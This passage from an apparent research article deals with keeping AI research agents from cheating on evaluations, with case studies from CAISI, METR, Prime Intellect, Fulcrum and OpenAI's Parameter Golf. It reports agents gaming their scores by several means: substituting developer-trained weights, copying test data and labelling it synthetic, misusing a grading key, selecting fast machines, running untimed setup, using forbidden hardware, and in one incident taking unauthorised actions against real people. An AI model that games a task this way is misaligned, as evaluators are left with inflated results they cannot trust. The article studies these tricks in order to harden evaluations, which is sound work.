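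The full lock added about 2% to the median running time when the agent changed nothing. With active agents, the regimes that locked the scorer added 25–31%. The file logging can miss reads by programs that the training code starts, and neither lock prevents an agent from corrupting the training data. Keeping the test data off the agent's machine is safer than relying on a log.

### Blocking or logging the network

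Without a network connection, an agent can't look up a published solution, download a stronger model or get training examples from one. CAISI's *Background* cites a finding by Scale AI that blocking Hugging Face, a site that hosts many benchmarks, lowered models' performance by about 15%.

An agent in a sandbox with no network access still has its own knowledge and everything on the local machine, which *Coding or Cheating?* (2026) describes as the only place left to search. CAISI once accidentally left a solution in a configuration file, and agents found it. Before a run, someone should therefore search the sandbox for old results, code histories and copies of the reference method.

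A complete block can also prevent legitimate work, such as installing software or reading documentation. According to CAISI's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating*, its coding evaluations now run fully offline, while its cybersecurity evaluations allow software installation and access to approved sites. For a test of post-training, the evaluator can usually install the necessary software in advance.

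An agent can get forbidden help from an approved service. PostTrainBench gave agents an OpenAI key for grading answers, and one agent used it to generate training data. Rank and colleagues could have prevented this by keeping the key outside the sandbox and letting agents submit answers for grading. The grades would still have given agents some of the stronger grading model's knowledge, so a strict limit would also have to cap the number of grading requests or replace the grader.

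Logging activity on an open network records what agents do but doesn't stop them. AISI's *Incident Report* describes a cybersecurity test in July 2026 that gave agents open internet access. Security staff noticed unusual data transfers out of the institute's systems, and an investigation found that agents had taken sustained, unauthorised action against real people and organisations.

Logs also need interpretation. *On Turn-Level Best-of-N Sampling for Scaling LLM Agents* (2026) uses an AI judge to decide whether the agent got the answer to a task from the network or only the knowledge to work it out. That distinction is sensible for a programming task but doesn't work in a test of invention, because a paper describing SDPO would give the agent both the background knowledge and the answer.

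### Fixing the starting weights and tracing the data

An agent can avoid training by submitting somebody else's model. Kimi K2.5 was supposed to post-train a model in PostTrainBench, but after repeated failures it submitted a version that the model's developer had already post-trained. Inspecting the final weights may not reveal such a substitution, because training is supposed to change the weights and the developer's version has the same structure.

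The evaluator can prevent this by rerunning the training. The harness loads the official starting weights, checks the file's fingerprint (a short code computed from its contents), and runs the agent's training program in a clean environment. AI4AI-Bench similarly accepts only source code and trains the model itself. This requires another training run and doesn't rule out distillation, since the official weights can still be trained on text written by a stronger model.

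To catch that text, the evaluator needs a record of where each training example came from. The record can include the file and line for supplied data, and the prompt and exact model version for generated text. The harness should create these records rather than the agent, because agents in PostTrainBench sometimes labelled copied test questions as synthetic.

Even an accurate record of data sources can fail to reveal contamination. One PostTrainBench test uses a public dataset whose "train" portion contains the evaluation questions. GPT-5.1 Codex Max often failed to notice this, and the auditors found violations with three of the four base models. In another case, Claude Opus 4.6 used a public collection of coding examples that included problems derived from a test. Both datasets would have looked legitimate in such a record, so the evaluator also has to compare the training examples with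 the test. A simple search for matching text will miss paraphrases.

Records of training examples also say nothing about knowledge that enters through a prompt or a reward function. A reviewer has to read those.

### How often CAISI found cheating

Hamin and Edelman report what CAISI found when it used an AI tool to search the logs of its past evaluations. Each rate below is the share of logs in which the model succeeded by cheating.

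| Benchmark | What the model was supposed to do | How it succeeded instead | Share of logs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybench | Solve a hacking puzzle | Found a published solution | 0.3% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Fix a software bug | Consulted a later version of the code | 0.1% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Fix a software bug | Passed the tests without a proper fix | 0.2% |
| CVE-Bench (internal version) | Exploit a specified vulnerability | Caused the required effect by other means | 4.8% |

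People confirmed every reported success, but the tool may have missed others, so these figures are lower bounds. Unsuccessful attempts were much more common. For example, every model tested on Cybench tried at least once to guess an answer without solving the puzzle.

The higher rate on CVE-Bench came partly from loopholes in particular tasks that several models discovered. METR found a similar concentration with o3, which gamed 0.7% of its runs across HCAST but every run on one RE-Bench task. A low average therefore gives little assurance about a research evaluation with only one or two tasks. The terminal-agent guideline cites an audit of five public benchmarks that found more than 15% of the tasks were open to reward hacking.

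Securing the test environment can greatly reduce exploits. In *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, Thaman (2026) tested 13 models in an ordinary environment and in one with stricter checks, a protected scorer and less access to files. The exploit rate fell from 6.5% to 0.8%, while the task success rate barely changed, from 83.2% to 82.8%. Protecting the scorer alone reduced exploits by 41.5%, and limiting file access alone reduced them by 36.9%. All the measures together reduced them by 87.7%.

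Thaman also found that models exploited harder versions of the tasks more often. Claude Sonnet 4.5's rate rose from 0% to 1.8%, a change too small to be conclusive by itself, but none of the 13 models' rates fell. Inventing a training algorithm is harder than any of these tasks, so low exploit rates on routine work may not carry over to it.

### Whether telling the agent is enough

Evidence from 2025 and 2026 is against relying on written rules alone, although they are much easier to set up than a secure environment. METR added different instructions to a task and ran o3 20 times with each. Telling o3 not to cheat, or to solve the task in the intended way, made almost no difference. When METR told o3 that its work would help scientists with research that had real consequences, it still gamed the task in 14 of 20 runs. METR acknowledges that o3 may have recognised the scenario as artificial.

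The wording of instructions may affect whether an agent games a task. *Reproducing METR's RE-bench reward hacking results* describes a replication in which o3 gamed all ten runs. Clearer instructions didn't help, but an instruction with more detail about the situation reduced the number to three. Ten runs are too few to show that this wording would work elsewhere.

Newer models respond unevenly to warnings. In half of their runs, Prasad and colleagues added a rule that warned agents against leakage, duplicated data and other shortcuts. The average rate of reward hacking fell only from 60.2% to 54.0%. GPT-5.4's rate fell from 62.2% to 37.8%, but DeepSeek V4 Pro's rose from 51.1% to 59.4%. In a further test, asking agents to assess the validity of each experiment had no clear effect. Six of the seven agents showed awareness of the problem in most of the runs where they exploited it, so misunderstanding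 doesn't seem to be the main cause. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) also found that models sometimes hacked simple games despite an explicit ban.

Agents may reward hack less if they can report a task that seems faulty or impossible. *Can escalation channels redirect reward hacking toward defect disclosure?* (2026) compared several approaches on eight models. A brief instruction against reward hacking reduced it in most models, but six still did it sometimes. A formal policy document lowered the overall rate to 9.7%. Combining the policy with a tool for reporting problems eliminated reward hacking in six of the eight models. Evaluators who give agents a file for recording ideas that the scope limit blocked could also invite them to report faulty tests there.

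### Writing the rules and sharing the transcripts

Agents still need written rules, because enforcing a secret limit would penalise them for reasonable choices. CAISI advises evaluators to state all the rules they intend to enforce and no others. Its old CVE-Bench instructions banned looking up any additional details about a vulnerability, although CAISI considered it legitimate to download and inspect the software's source code. The new instructions allow this but ban outside analyses of the vulnerability. Under a separate rule, causing the required effect by other means counts as failure. Clearer rules also reduced false alarms when CAISI's AI tool reviewed the transcripts.

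The same approach works for a scope limit. The harness should repeat the rules during long runs because earlier instructions may drop out of the agent's context window. CAISI recommends discarding the affected runs when violations are rare and adding an automatic check to the scoring when they are common.

CAISI also encourages evaluators to publish transcripts. When users of SWE-bench Verified discovered that agents could find later fixes in the code's history, public logs let them check how much this had affected the leaderboard. CAISI had allowed internet access on the same benchmark, and learned from other evaluators' transcripts that they had not. If some tasks must stay secret, an evaluator can publish transcripts from a representative subset. If even that is impossible, CAISI suggests describing the test configuration and how reviewers looked for cheating. For a research evaluation,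 that description should include the exact rules, the network policy and the fingerprint of the starting weights.

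## Preventing gains from luck, extra compute and timing

Even if a secure scorer measures each submission correctly, an agent that can use it a hundred times can keep the highest score, which will be partly due to luck. An agent can also raise its score by using more compute than the baseline or by doing some of the work outside the timed period.

### How repeated scoring produces false improvements

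If an agent runs an unchanged method ten times and the scores follow a bell curve, the best score will be, on average, about 1.5 standard deviations (a measure of spread) above the method's true mean. The gap is about 1.0 standard deviations for four runs and 2.5 for 100.

A significance test makes such false gains rarer but does not rule them out. If a worthless change passes the test one time in a thousand, and an agent tries *n* such changes independently, the chance that at least one passes is

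1 − 0.999<sup>*n*</sup>

This comes to 1% for ten tries, about 10% for 100 and 63% for 1,000.

The effect shows up on the leaderboard of the Fast Gemma Challenge, which ranks entrants by how many tokens per second a language model generates on their setup. In August 2026, a commenter on a forum post by SeaWolf-AI, one of the entrants, collected 71 results that used the same configuration. They averaged 507.19 tokens per second, with a standard deviation of 2.00. One competitor's leading score of 510.84 was the best of 15 results, and the commenter calculated that chance alone should bring the best of 15 to about 510.70. SeaWolf-AI's five published results averaged 510.09, but 23 consecutive runs on almost the same configuration, with none left out, averaged 507.11.

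Agents can also misjudge their own results in this way. METR (2026) had six agents compete in the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed standard as fast as possible. Agents running on GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 logged a series of improvements, but their final programs were no faster than the baseline when METR reran them. For every solution where an agent claimed progress, METR did at least 40 reruns.

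Luck is a bigger problem when an agent builds on whatever has scored best so far. In *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (Hu and Tang, 2026), Qwen models repeatedly rewrote their own instructions and kept a rewrite if it scored better on a small set of questions. After the first round, only 4–39% of the rewrites, depending on the setting, were real improvements. The final score overstated the model's accuracy on unused questions by 13 to 20 percentage points when the set had 16 questions, and by 1 to 5 points when it had 256.

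Some systems apply strict rules before accepting a gain. The one in *AutoScientists* (2026) estimates the noise, and if a gain is smaller than two standard deviations, it reruns the change on a second seed and accepts it only if both runs beat the current best. But none of the stricter rules that Hu and Tang tested beat simply keeping the top score over whole runs. An evaluator therefore has little reason to dictate how an agent chooses among its own experiments, and it is more useful to measure the final result again on something that played no part in the choice. Hu and Tang found that 64 unused questions removed the average bias, though single estimates were still off by about 6 points.

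When fresh test data are scarce, the evaluator can ration what the agent learns from the old data. Sun, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?*, tell the agent only which candidate the evaluator accepted, if any, and never the scores. They also divide one allowance for error, α, among all the comparisons that could arise. In round *t*, after *p* acceptances and with *K* candidates per round, each candidate gets

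α / [*t*(*t* + 1) · (*p* + 1)(*p* + 2) · C(*t* − 1, *p*) · *K*<sup>*p*+1</sup>]

where C(*t* − 1, *p*) counts the ways the acceptances could fall among the earlier rounds. With an overall allowance of 5% and eight candidates per round, a candidate in round 10 must meet a standard of about one in 35,000 if the evaluator has accepted nothing so far. After one acceptance, the standard is about one in 7.6 million. In the researchers' experiments, this method reduced the share of acceptances that were false from as much as 20.7% to zero, with almost no loss of final performance. It suits tests with thousands of cheap examples, like theirs, much better than tests in which every measurement is a full training run.

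Reused tests have often remained more reliable than these results suggest. *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?* (2026) cites an analysis of more than 100 Kaggle competitions that found little evidence of severe overfitting. One explanation is that entrants mostly react to convincing new records, so they learn little about the test from other scores. *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* (2026) suggests that research agents also tend to succeed with simple strategies, which limits overfitting. An agent that deliberately exploits the feedback poses a greater risk. In *Signed Compression Progress on a Sealed Audit is Goodhart-Resistant* (2026), a simulated attacker overfitted a reused test in all 20 trials. It failed in all 20 when the scorer rounded its results, drew fresh subsamples or reported only new records. The Kaggle evidence is also less reassuring when gains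 are only about 1%, as they were for METR's best agents.

### Prime Intellect's optimizer speedrun

Prime Intellect's *Measuring Autonomous AI Research*, published in August 2026, is the largest public study of agents in this kind of contest. Prime Intellect, a company that trains models and builds tools for automated research, did 153 runs with 18 models. Each run used a machine with eight H200 chips, and the longest lasted more than eight days.

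The task was the nanoGPT optimizer speedrun. Entrants train a model with 124 million weights until its validation loss, which measures its errors on text it has not trained on, falls to 3.28. The score is the number of training steps this takes, so lower is better.

The agents had a rulebook covering what they could edit, what counted as a record and how to use the machine. The contest allows only listed changes. According to Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026), which describes an earlier experiment, it fixes the data and the model's architecture. Entrants may change the optimizer, the learning-rate schedule, the initial weights, and related settings such as weight decay, which pulls weights towards zero.

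The agents had no internet access beyond a logged connection to their own language model. They knew that a better method existed, but not what it was. At first, an AI monitor audited every run hourly. After hundreds of reports without any cheating or escape from the sandbox, Prime Intellect switched the monitor off and checked for cheating when reviewing results.

Earlier abuses had shaped these arrangements. Some agents had manipulated the number of runs to pass the statistical test, and some had stopped runs far too early. An agent can manipulate the number of runs by checking the average after each one and adding no more once the average passes.

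In the May experiment, two agents, running on GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, carried out more than 10,000 training runs between them, enough for about 1,300 eight-run tests. If all of those had been independent tests of worthless changes, each with a one-in-a-thousand chance of passing, the probability of at least one passing would have been 73%.

The May agents also found a way to exploit the step count. For example, they planned a schedule of 3,050 steps but counted only the 2,920 it took to reach the target. The learning rate at that point was higher than it would have been at the end of a 2,920-step schedule. Whether this is a discovery about schedules or a trick depends on whether the rules require a run to complete its planned schedule.

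### The record rule

To claim a record in the August study, an agent ran a script that trained its recipe eight times on fixed seeds. The script saved the exact code and all eight losses. A separate program, which the agent could not edit, accepted the claim if the mean loss was below 3.27859 instead of 3.28. Prime Intellect chose this margin so that a recipe would pass on luck alone about once in a thousand tests.

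These figures imply a noise level. On a bell curve, a result lies more than 3.09 standard deviations below the mean one time in a thousand. Averaging eight runs divides the standard deviation of a single run, σ, by √8. So

3.09 × σ / √8 = 3.28 − 3.27859 = 0.00141

and σ is about 0.0013. The noise estimate in the rulebook was slightly too high. If the threshold relies on the same estimate, the true rate of false passes is below one in a thousand.

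The margin also rejects some real successes. A recipe with a true mean of 3.278 would pass about 90% of the time, but one with a true mean of 3.279, which also beats 3.28, would pass only about 18% of the time. An agent can usually get such a recipe to pass by adding a few training steps, so the strict rule makes the record slightly worse.

Fixing the seeds and the number of runs stops the agent from training on 30 seeds and reporting the best eight, or adding runs until the average passes. The agent also gains little from testing an identical recipe again, because the seeds are the same. The loss still changes slightly, since the chips don't perform every calculation in the same order, but it varies much less than it does between seeds.

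The agent can still make a trivial edit, such as raising the learning rate from 0.0250 to 0.0251, and test the result as a new recipe. The edit may do nothing useful on average but still shift the eight losses, which gives the agent another chance to pass. In the talk *the era of (auto) research*, the study's lead author, Bakouch (2026), says a training run takes 15 to 20 minutes. An agent that did nothing but test variants for 8.7 days could therefore complete roughly 80 to 100 eight-run tests. If the tests were independent and no variant had a true mean loss below 3.28, the chance of at least one false record would approach 10%.

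In practice the chance is probably lower, because similar recipes tend to be lucky or unlucky on the same seeds. Agents in 42 of about 100 runs discovered the small variation between identical runs, which Prime Intellect had deliberately not mentioned. Several of them then compared recipes on the same seed, which let them detect differences that the variation between seeds would have hidden. This is good experimental practice, but an agent that repeatedly sees the same eight losses can also gradually fit its recipe to those seeds, and only a test on new seeds would reveal it. Eight runs on new seeds would take under three hours, which is short compared with a search that lasts for days.

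Evaluators should also test the checking rule on results that should pass and results that should fail. An agent *Leaderboard* for the same contest, started in April 2026, requires (3.28 − mean) / √*n* to be less than 0.005, where *n* is the number of runs. This accepts a mean of 3.30, which misses the target, and rejects a single run at 3.27, which beats it. The organisers presumably meant to multiply by √*n* and require a result of more than 0.005, which would match their rule that a single run must score below 3.275.

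### What the agents achieved

The agents started from a baseline of 3,290 steps, and the best human claim stood at 2,600. Claude Fable 5 did best, with 2,726 steps:

(3,290 − 2,726) / (3,290 − 2,600) = 564 / 690 = 81.7%

Claude Opus 5 closed 53.6% of the gap, and GPT-5.6 Sol closed 35.9%. Luck in the record test might explain the last few steps of a record, but it could hardly explain a gain of 564 steps.

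How the evaluator measures the baseline affects small gains more than large ones. The baseline was accepted on the public leaderboard at 3,250 steps but needed 3,290 to pass Prime Intellect's test. GPT-5.5 reached 3,234, which closed 8.1% of the gap to the human record. If Prime Intellect had kept the published 3,250 while holding agents to its own test, GPT-5.5 would have closed only 2.5%. The human record of 2,600 has the same problem, because it was an open claim on the public leaderboard. If it needed 40 more steps to pass the same test, the share of the gap that Fable 5 closed would rise to 86.8%.

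The agents themselves were another source of chance. Prime Intellect usually launched at least three runs per model, compared them after about 24 hours and continued the most promising one. Two runs of the same model typically differed by about 54 steps at that point, or 8 percentage points of the gap. If the results follow a bell curve, the best of three would beat a typical run by about 40 steps. The 10-step difference between Opus 5 and Kimi K3 is therefore weak evidence of which is the better researcher.

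No run produced a fundamentally new method. The successful ingredients all resembled published ones. Most models found similar ideas, but the better ones tested them more carefully. They ran borderline results on three seeds instead of one, retested failed ideas after the recipe changed, and removed components that no longer helped. Weaker models often rejected an idea after testing it on one seed or mistook their own bugs for evidence against it. So Fable 5's 81.7% is a real improvement within the scope limit, but it reflects careful experimentation much more than invention.

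Prime Intellect says it is hard to tell whether the lack of new ideas comes from the speedrun or from the models. The speedrun favours small adjustments, since a new optimizer starts out untuned and has to beat a carefully tuned one. In Parameter Golf, an OpenAI contest in which most entrants used coding agents, many of the 2,000-plus submissions were also small changes to existing top entries, according to OpenAI's *What Parameter Golf taught us*.

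People have, however, invented methods in speedruns. METR notes that Muon, now a widely used optimizer, came from the NanoGPT contest, and that later human entries increasingly relied on original ideas. But those entrants had about two years and could build on each other's work. In May, Prime Intellect also required every idea to pass a novelty check, and its agents then failed to improve on the baseline. This suggests a limit in the models, though only two were tested, and both are older than the best ones in the August study.

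### Ways to hold cost equal

A method can also beat the baseline by using more resources. Evaluators can limit a training run's resources in several ways, but each limit still allows a different trivial way to beat the baseline.

| What the evaluator holds equal | Trivial route | Partial remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Training steps | Do more work in each step | Fix the batch size and cap the time per step |
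| Wall-clock time | Move work outside the timed region | Let the harness control the clock |
| Arithmetic operations | Use cheaper or uncounted operations | Fix the numerical precision and cap memory |
| Total experiment budget | Find a method that is expensive to use | Cap the cost of each training run as well |

**Training steps** are easy to count and do not depend on the hardware. They also give a fair chance to a new optimizer whose code is still slow. But Prime Intellect's contest has no time limit, so an agent can add time-consuming calculations to every step. Fable 5's recipe needs 17% fewer steps than the baseline, but it would save no time if each step took 21% longer.

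**Wall-clock time** is closer to what a developer pays for, but the evaluator has to decide what to time. The rules of *modded-nanogpt*, the public version of the speedrun, leave some preparation untimed but ban a setting that used about 25 minutes of untimed compilation. METR's agents tried to report their own times and to start from a model they had already trained. METR then had a protected program control the timer and check that the model was untrained before timing began.

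Agents can exploit the end of the timed region too. Some of METR's agents stopped training the first time the loss reached the target. Loss fluctuates, so stopping then amounts to picking the luckiest of many measurements within a single run. The contest's maintainer rejected such changes as brittle.

Entrants can also shift computation from training to evaluation. Parameter Golf allowed ten minutes for training, and its rules on *Record submissions* set a separate ten-minute limit for evaluation. One valid entry kept training during evaluation, using only text that had already been scored. Without the evaluation limit, entrants could have shifted as much computation to that stage as they liked.

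Times also differ between machines. In one NanoGPT submission, the existing record was 86.10 seconds, but reproducing it on the entrant's machine took 86.74 seconds. The new method took 86.22 seconds on that machine, so a direct comparison with the old record would have hidden a real improvement. The maintainer instead subtracted the 0.52-second gain from the old record and set the new one at 85.58 seconds.

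Even when timing is perfectly accurate, a faster time can come from good engineering as well as better algorithms. GPT-5.5 cut the time by about 0.4% by rewriting the data-loading code. The maintainer liked this change best, but it would be out of scope in a test of training algorithms.

**Counting arithmetic operations** removes the effect of hardware differences and most of the advantage of faster code. But the count ignores the time chips spend moving data, which is often substantial. An agent can store results and look them up instead of recalculating them. It can also switch to less precise numbers, if the count treats an 8-bit multiplication like a 32-bit one. And a method with few operations can still run slowly if the chip can't perform many of them at once.

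**A total experiment budget** limits how many chances an agent has to get a lucky result, but it doesn't stop the agent from submitting a method that costs ten times as much to use. METR allowed up to $10,000 per run for model use and computing combined, and experiments accounted for about 70–90% of the cost in most runs. A budget in dollars gives cheaper models more attempts. Prime Intellect compared its agents at equal time, equal numbers of experiments and equal amounts of generated text, and Fable 5 and Opus 5 led in all three comparisons.

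For a test of new optimizers, it seems best to count training steps, cap the time per step and fix the experiment budget. If the aim is faster training by any means, wall-clock time is a better measure. Epoch's correction for Sol's slow method shows why an evaluator should choose the measure before seeing any results.

### A rule to adopt

The safest arrangement lets the agent search freely and then measures its final choice on new seeds. *Agentic AutoResearch for Space Autonomy* (2026) works this way, reporting the mean over new seeds instead of the agent's best run. For an optimizer test, the rule might read:

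> You may run any experiments within the budget, and the harness will log them all. When you finish, submit one recipe with a fixed number of training steps. We will train it and the baseline for that many steps, 17 times each, on seeds you have not seen. We will alternate between recipe and baseline runs on the same machine. We will credit a gain only if it exceeds the published minimum and a gain that large would occur by chance less than once in a thousand tests. A step may take at most 10% longer than a baseline step. All preparation counts towards the time, except a standard warm-up that we run ourselves.

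The number of runs depends on the noise and on the smallest gain worth detecting, *d*. To detect a true gain of that size nine times out of ten, with a one-in-a-thousand risk of a false pass, each method needs about

*n* = 2 × (3.09 + 1.28)<sup>2</sup> × σ<sup>2</sup> / *d*<sup>2</sup>

runs. With σ = 0.0013 and *d* = 0.002, this gives 17 after rounding up. Halving the gain to 0.001 raises the number to 65. In Prime Intellect's contest, the 34 runs would take between 8 and 12 hours. An evaluator who can't afford enough runs should raise the minimum gain, not lower the standard of proof.

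If agents may submit more than one recipe, the evaluator should divide the allowed risk among the submissions. With five submissions, each would need to meet a standard of one in 5,000. *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) divides its allowed risk in the same way, and requires the evaluator to freeze each candidate before collecting fresh data to test it. The evaluator should also publish the result of every run of every agent, because choosing the best one afterwards would favour lucky runs.

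## Handling loopholes discovered after the run

Even a careful evaluator finds some loopholes only after an agent has used them. By then the agent has a score, obtained in a way the rules did not clearly forbid. The evaluator can add a rule and try again, but the next agent may find a loophole that the new rule doesn't cover (the whack-a-mole problem).

### Why closing one loophole leads to another

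*Nearest unblocked strategy*, an article in the online encyclopedia Arbital, describes the same pattern in AI systems generally. If a programmer adds a penalty to rule out the action an AI judges best for meeting its goal, the AI may next choose the most similar action that escapes the penalty. In the article's example, an AI that is supposed to make people happy plans to give them heroin, and the programmer adds a penalty for administering heroin. The AI still has the same goal, so some other drug may now look best.

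*Nearest unblocked strategy versus learning patches* explains why the replacement tends to be so similar. The AI attempted the forbidden behaviour because it scored highly, and very similar behaviour will probably score highly too.

For example, a research agent's best honest method might score 55, while reading the test answers from a file would score 90, reading them from a backup copy would score 88, and training on close paraphrases of the test would score 70. If the evaluator blocks only the first file, an agent that simply pursues the highest score will use the backup. It will use the honest method only after the evaluator has closed all three loopholes, since each scores above 55. On an easier task, where the honest method scored 75, closing the first two would be enough. This may partly explain why the models in Thaman's tests exploited loopholes more often on harder tasks.

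Other loopholes remain useful to the agent even after it has made a legitimate improvement, because it can combine the two. A trick that cuts the measured time by a hundredth of a second does so for a good program as well as a bad one.

Evaluators can often do better by changing the measurement than by banning a particular move. For example, keeping every copy of the answers off the agent's machine removes both the 90 and the 88. A new loophole is likely after each fix but not certain, because real agents don't examine every option and some obey a clear rule.

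### Fulcrum's CIFAR-10 speedrun

In July 2026 the research group Fulcrum tested whether AI agents could break the record in the CIFAR-10 speedrun. Entrants train a network on a single Nvidia A100 chip until it correctly classifies 94% of the test images in CIFAR-10, a collection of 32-by-32-pixel photographs. The company Hiverge held the record, at 1.978 seconds. Fulcrum ran Claude Fable 5, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 five times each, with 100 million tokens per run and no internet access. The agents could send programs to a remote scorer hundreds of times, and only the best result counted.

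Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 could not improve on Hiverge's program, so Fulcrum started them from the previous record, airbench, which Jordan timed at 2.59 seconds in *CIFAR-10 Airbench*. The models then mostly shortened the training and adjusted settings.

Fable 5 improved on Hiverge's program, mainly through progressive resizing. It trained the network first on images shrunk to 24 by 24 pixels, then on 28 by 28, and finally at full size. The smallest images have 56% as many pixels as the originals, so the early steps take much less compute. Smaller images carry less information, so the network needs slightly more training, but the method still saves time overall. Four of Fable's five runs used it.

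Progressive resizing was new to this speedrun but already known in the field. MosaicML's *Progressive Image Resizing* describes the same trade-off and mentions experiments on CIFAR-10 itself. Opus 4.8 had put the technique on a list of ideas but never tested it, and wrongly believed that airbench already used it.

Fable's best program took 1.828 seconds once Fulcrum had removed the gains it considered illegitimate:

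(1.978 − 1.828) / 1.978 = 7.6%

Resizing accounts for only part of that figure. The program also changed the network's pooling, which condenses its image features, and ran some operations more efficiently. An evaluator who wanted to credit only training algorithms would have to remove the efficiency gains as well.

#### What the audit removed

Fable's program prepared the network's first layer and generated all the randomly altered training images before timing began, so the timed part only had to replay a recorded sequence of chip operations. Hiverge's program did this preparation within the timed part. Fulcrum closed the loophole by counting setup in every program's time.

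Fable also exploited differences between machines. Fulcrum rented its chips from a cloud service, where some machines ran faster than others, and Fable kept resubmitting code to try to get a fast one. The scorer averaged all results from identical code, which should have reduced the effect of lucky results. In one run, Fable got around this by submitting trivially different copies, so that each had its own average. Fulcrum's final measurements used a single class of machine and averaged over many machines.

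The third trick was a cooling pause. Fable noticed that the first trial in each batch ran about 0.02 seconds faster than the next three, and suspected that the chip's temperature or clock speed was the cause. It added 60 seconds of untimed sleep before each trial, which let the chip recover from its power limit and saved about 0.009 seconds.

| How Fulcrum timed Fable's best program | Time in seconds | Apparent gain over 1.978 |
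|---|---|---|
| Preparation untimed, fast machines selected | 1.726 | 12.7% |
| Preparation untimed, average over many machines | 1.766 | 10.7% |
| Preparation timed, average over many machines | 1.828 | 7.6% |

Without the audit, untimed work and fast machines would have accounted for about 40% of the apparent improvement. Even the 12.7% figure is not a like-for-like comparison, because Hiverge's program would also have run faster on selected machines.

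#### Checking that the times are comparable

The scorer the agents used during the search gave slower times than the harness Fulcrum used for its final analysis. It timed Hiverge's program at about 2.16 seconds instead of 1.98, and airbench at 3.7 seconds instead of 2.59. The ratios are 1.09 and 1.43, so no single factor converts one set of times into the other.

Partway through its best run, Fable reported 1.871 seconds against a baseline of 2.168, an improvement of 13.7%. Comparing the 1.871 with Hiverge's published time would have given 5.4%. Neither percentage is right for the audited program, because only the 1.978 and the 1.828 were measured in the same harness under the same rules, with 200 runs of each program.

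The raw results also made the three models look almost equal, although only Fable had beaten the record. By the search scorer, Fable had improved its starting program by 22.0%, Opus 4.8 by 22.9% and GPT-5.5 by 23.4%. But Fable started from a much faster program. Fulcrum had also lengthened airbench's training, because the original sometimes missed 94% when the scorer ran only a few trials. Fulcrum attributes most of the other two models' gains to undoing this change.

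#### What Fable seemed to think was legitimate

Fable described the three tricks differently in its messages. It listed the untimed preparation among its main techniques and apparently considered it fair. It called the search for fast machines a "machine-lottery strategy" and its near-identical programs "risk-free lottery tickets". After adding the cooling pause, it proposed to attempt "one more genuine speedup", which implies it did not count the pause as one. Fulcrum's impression is that Fable knew these gains were not real improvements in training but did not think of them as cheating.

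The instructions may have encouraged this. In its best run, Fable announced that it was done after using about half its tokens. The harness automatically told it to keep improving until the budget ran out, and Fable then came up with the cooling pause. In another run, Fable began about 60 rounds of searching for fast machines right after the same prompt. In a third, it responded to the prompt by turning to a second GPU, although the contest allows only one, and ended with a recorded time of 1.1435 seconds. An evaluator can remove some of this pressure by letting the agent stop when it has no more honest ideas.

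### Parameter Golf and the caches

Fulcrum could audit the runs after they had finished, but contest organisers often have to make rulings while people are still competing. OpenAI's Parameter Golf contest ran from March 18 to April 30, 2026 (OpenAI, 2026). Entrants trained a language model small enough to fit, with its code, into 16 megabytes. Models were scored in bits per byte, the average number of bits needed to encode each byte of unseen text using the model's predictions. Lower was better, and the baseline scored about 1.22. The contest guide, *Record submissions*, encouraged entrants to push evaluation methods as aggressively as training methods.

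Many entrants added an n-gram cache, a table that counts which tokens have followed each short sequence in the text scored so far. When a sequence comes up again, the program uses the table to adjust the model's prediction. This is a legitimate way to exploit repetition, as long as the adjusted probabilities for all possible next tokens add up to 100%.

In the disputed caches, the program looked up only the token that turned out to be correct and raised its probability, without calculating what probabilities the table would have given the alternatives. Unrelated sequences also shared slots in the table, so almost any token could have appeared likely if the program had looked it up.

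Suppose the model gives the correct token a probability of 50%, so encoding it takes log₂(1/0.5) = 1 bit. The cache raises that probability to 90% but leaves the other tokens with their original combined 50%. The calculated length falls to 0.15 bits, but the probabilities now add up to 140%, so nobody could use them to encode the text.

RoyiRa (2026), in *Record*, reported that the disputed evaluation step lowered the score from 1.1271 to 0.1003. The entry included a table showing that it met six constraints on time, size and the order of scoring, but an organiser disallowed it for using the correct token to adjust the probabilities. OpenAI's *Pull requests* (2026), the contest's list of submissions, included a March 27 claim of 0.00000035, a rate at which a million bytes of text would take about a third of one bit.

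One correction shows how little these caches contributed. Idan3011 (2026) claimed a score of 0.3922 with a cache described as normalised, meaning that its probabilities summed to one. Another participant found that they did not, corrected the calculation and got 1.5134. The same model scored 1.1478 without the cache, so the cache had made its predictions worse.

According to dentity007 (2026), in *Record*, one organiser was "leaning toward legal" on the caches on March 26. The next day the same organiser ruled against them in a comment on someone else's entry. By April 11 more than 15 entries had been closed under this ruling. dentity007 had asked about the question on April 2, received no answer, and still believed on April 13 that it was open. Announcing a ruling only in the discussion of another submission is inadequate, because other entrants may not see it.

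#### The next loophole

Maio's *Return to the Competition* describes the ban from an entrant's side. Maio had scored 0.9642 with a cache, and the ruling put that entry at risk the day Maio published an article about it. When Maio returned to the contest on April 2, the leading technique was Scored-position Learned Output Tuning (SLOT), which leaves the model's weights unchanged and fits a small set of correction numbers to each stretch of text during evaluation. SLOT lowered the score of a model Maio had submitted earlier from 1.1229 to 0.9462, then 0.8637, then 0.7406.

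Standard SLOT fits its corrections to the same tokens it then scores. This again lets the answers influence the predictions, though without a table of counts. Another participant had demonstrated this by changing one token, which altered the model's predictions at other positions.

Maio then built a version that learned only from text already scored, and reports that it lost 95% of the gain. The scores given are 1.1775 with this version and 1.1602 without SLOT, so this version made the model slightly worse, unless Maio swapped the two numbers. Either way, nearly all of SLOT's benefit came from seeing the answers.

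Training on the test text also came back in a new form. In *Record*, minh-stakc (2026) claimed a score of 0.8173, but an organiser closed the entry in March as equivalent to training on the test. In April, *SP8192 + Pre-Quant AdamW TTT + Compiled TTT* described a model that had made six training passes over the validation text before its weights were compressed. It claimed 1.0587 against a leading score of 1.0810, and a volunteer reviewer flagged it as probably illegal. A gain of 0.02 looks like ordinary progress and invites less suspicion than a score of 0.8173, so later loopholes can be harder to notice than the ones an evaluator has already closed.

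OpenAI reports that when submissions outside the guidelines scored unusually well, other entrants' AI agents sometimes copied them and took the same approach further. A slow ruling on one submission can therefore affect many others.

### How modded-nanogpt changed its rules

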